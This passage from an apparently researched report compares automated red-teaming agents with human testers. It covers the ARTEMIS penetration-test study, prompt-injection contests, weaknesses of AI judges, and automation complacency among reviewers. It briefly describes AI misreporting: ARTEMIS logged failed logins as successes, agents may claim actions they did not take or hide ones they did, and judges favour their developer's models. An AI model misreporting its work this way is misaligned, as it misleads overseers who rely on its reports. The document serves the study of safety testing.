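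| Tester | Valid findings | Share of reports that were valid | Place | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked professional | 13 | 100% | 1st | $2,000 |
| ARTEMIS using several companies' models | 9 | 82% | 2nd | $59 an hour |
| ARTEMIS using GPT-5 | 6 | 55% | 7th | $18 an hour |
| Lowest-ranked professional | 3 | 100% | 13th | $2,000 |
| All ten professionals together | 49 distinct | – | – | $20,000 |

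The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten people under the study's scoring rule, which rewarded technically complex findings as well as severe ones. One professional made 13 valid findings and had a higher severity score than ARTEMIS but came fourth because most of them were simpler. Ranked by the number of valid findings alone, ARTEMIS would have come third.

The ten people also found far more together than any one of them did alone. Most of them found the same two weaknesses, but most of the other weaknesses were each found by only one or two people. So a developer choosing between one agent and a varied group of ten shouldn't rely on the individual rankings. Repeated runs of ARTEMIS might also have found different weaknesses, but the researchers ran each version only once.

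The study's summary compares $18 an hour for some versions of ARTEMIS with $60 for a professional, but the version that came second cost $59. The ARTEMIS figures cover only the charges for using the models. A researcher watched the agents at all times, ready to stop them, and a member of the university's IT staff monitored the network. Adding their wages would make the agents more expensive, though one person might be able to supervise several agents at once.

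People and agents missed different things. ARTEMIS could investigate several leads at once, while one professional noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it. ARTEMIS also broke into an old server that people gave up on because their browsers wouldn't load its login page. But it struggled with graphical interfaces and missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten people found. It also reported some failed logins as successes.

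Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four weaknesses it had missed, and it found each of them at least once. Its main difficulty seems to have been finding where to look, which a human tester could help with.

The study is small, and real penetration tests usually last one or two weeks. ARTEMIS also ran on models from 2025, so newer agents may have overcome some of its weaknesses. The larger problem in applying the results to AI safety testing is that the target was a computer network, and a break-in is easier to verify than a harmful answer from a chatbot.

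### Comparisons on AI systems

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares automated and manual attacks on AI systems. People who used any automation succeeded at 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for those working by hand. Purely automated approaches succeeded 76.9% of the time and mixed ones 63.1%. But people chose their own methods, and only 3% to 5% automated anything. Those who did may have been better programmers or have picked challenges that suited a script. The lower rate for mixed approaches is also hard to interpret, because people may have turned to manual attacks when their scripts failed. Pearce and Landers of Dreadnode also co-wrote this paper.

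Rules can also put people at a disadvantage in a comparison. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, entrants collectively beat every scenario in the comparison, although their task was harder than the automated attack's. Both had to trigger a harmful action, but entrants also had to leave the AI agent able to finish the user's original job. The researchers applied the easier standard to both in their main results, but entrants had already spent effort on meeting the harder one. However, the entrants also had the advantage of hundreds of people's ideas.

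A more recent study, *Render Before Reading* (2026), used both human and automated attacks to test a defence that turns outside text into an image before an AI agent reads it. People submitted 2,894 attacks, and 386 (13%) worked against at least one model. The researchers pooled these with the automated attacks to estimate the worst case, since different attackers may succeed on different tasks. Pooling makes sense for a developer who wants to find as many weaknesses as possible, and it doesn't require deciding whether people or automated attackers are better.

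No published study appears to compare the distinct failures that people and AI agents find when given the same safety test, time and judge. *Comparison requires valid measurement* still describes manual testing as critical for discovering new kinds of attack, which fits Dheekonda's view of what people do well. Neither source supports this claim with a controlled comparison.

### Does testers' distrust of the tools still make sense?

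In the interviews for *Organization Matters*, published in 2025, 11 of 15 red-teamers had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the available ones, which they called inaccurate, poor performers or unsuited to their needs. A few used AI for particular jobs. One tester could not find enough convincing misinformation online, so he had ChatGPT write several versions of each piece he found, and his whole team adopted the method.

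The complaint about poor performance is now the most out of date, at least for generating attacks. The Dreadnode agent and ARTEMIS both did work that would have taken people many hours. But the interviewees also doubted that a program could judge harmful content, and newer evidence supports them. Business Standard reports Anthropic's warning that an AI judge may pass a reply containing harmful information because it also contains a disclaimer. AI judges can also favour longer answers and models from their own developer.

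Judging is harder still when the target is an agent that can act. *GreyZone* (2026) explains that an agent may seem to comply without carrying out the harmful action, or give a harmless-looking reply that leaves out something it did. For example, it might say it has deleted a company's files when it hasn't. A program can check the files, so not every difficult verdict needs a person. People are more useful when the dispute is about what counts as harm.

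Human judges can also be much stricter than a program. *RedTWIZ* (2025) describes a tournament in which an automated code-checking tool accepted most of the successful attacks by one team's system. Human annotators accepted only a small share, and none against one of the five target models. The two may have been checking for different faults, so the gap doesn't measure the tool's error rate.

The interviews are therefore a poor guide to what automated attackers can do in late 2026, but a better one to what still worries people about automated verdicts. The testers may also have had worse tools than the best available when they were interviewed. None of the newer studies described here asked working red-teamers whether they now trust their tools.

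### Working after a machine

When attacks are automated, a manager can no longer tell from the number of attacks whether anyone worked hard. Anthropic's 50 busiest crowdworkers averaged roughly 620 attacks each over eight months, and Dreadnode's operator exceeded that in an afternoon. Most of the human effort now goes into choosing goals and checking results, where loafing is harder to see.

The best evidence on this comes from factory inspection. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students search 320 images of circuit boards for defects, which took about 90 minutes. Some worked alone, while others believed that a robot arm had already inspected the boards, and saw its marks around the defects. The researchers had faked the robot's inspection, marking every defect in the first three quarters of the session but leaving five unmarked in the last quarter.

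Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, while students following the robot found 3.3. Both groups uncovered around 90% of each image and spent about the same time searching. The researchers suspect that those who followed the robot kept looking but paid less attention to what they saw.

The result is statistically fragile because it appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would have just missed the usual threshold for significance. In an earlier experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis, people who worked with a robot to fill gift bags did no worse than people who worked alone.

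Using the robot would still have been worthwhile. It marked 91 of the 96 defects, so a student who kept its marks and found an average of 3.3 more would have had about 94. Students working alone found about 77, or 80%. The lapse in attention mattered for the five defects the robot missed. Students who worked after the robot overlooked an average of 1.7 of these, about twice as many as those working alone.

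In AI testing, the experiment most closely matches the work of a person reading transcripts that an automated judge has marked safe. If the judge has been right for weeks, the reader may open every file, spend the usual time on it and still miss a dangerous reply. The experiment is less relevant to someone checking a list of alleged failures, whose main risk is accepting a false alarm. The researchers also say the effect still needs testing with AI that has no physical body.

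A heavy workload may make the problem worse. Cymek cites research that people working with a machine cut their effort on the shared task more when they have a lot to do, as an operator with hundreds of findings would. Planted faults may help here too. Cymek describes how airport scanners insert images of fake threats among real luggage scans, and a developer could similarly plant faulty transcripts among those its AI judge has passed.

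### Less harm or less say?

Supporters of automation argue that it costs less, tests more widely and spares people from harmful material. Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, accept these benefits but warn that red-teaming could repeat the history of content moderation. Social media companies automated much of that work to save money and review more posts. Moderators then had to work faster without more support, and automated filters could add to their work by flagging harmless posts, including posts about LGBTQ+ issues.

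An agent that writes the attacks should greatly reduce the harm to human testers if that harm comes from playing the abuser, but if it comes from reading the replies, the agent may make things worse by producing more of them. The Dreadnode run alone produced 232 findings that its judge rated critical.

An agent can try thousands of variations that no person would have time to write, but standard attacks may miss harms that depend on a community's customs or politics. Zhang and colleagues point out that automated moderation removed pictures of breastfeeding but missed hate speech on Facebook during the crisis in Myanmar.

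The two sides disagree most about testers' discretion. Dheekonda and colleagues argue that their agent frees testers from writing code and setting up each attack, so they can think about strategy. Zhang and colleagues fear that testers will lose their skills and their say in the work. The same tool could have either effect. An operator who can redirect the agent after a strange reply gains freedom, while one who only clicks "confirm" or "reject" loses it. Someone who never writes attacks may also become worse at recognising a new one.

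Contests already give some experts a narrow role. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest with a $171,800 prize pool in which AI systems made the first judgements and human experts from the UK AI Security Institute handled entrants' appeals that needed detailed review.

Zhang and colleagues would rather use automation to build on people's expertise. A tool could write variations on an expert's prompt, introduce new testers to disturbing material gradually, or redraw realistic images in an artistic style to make them less upsetting to review. They did not test these ideas. A redrawn image might hide the detail that makes it harmful, so testers could keep the option of viewing the original.

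Developers could also report the hours people spent setting goals, supervising agents and checking findings. A report that gives only the number of attacks and the price of the model leaves out people like the researcher who watched ARTEMIS. Listing the hours would show how much human work the automation still required, and whether anyone had time to read what it produced.
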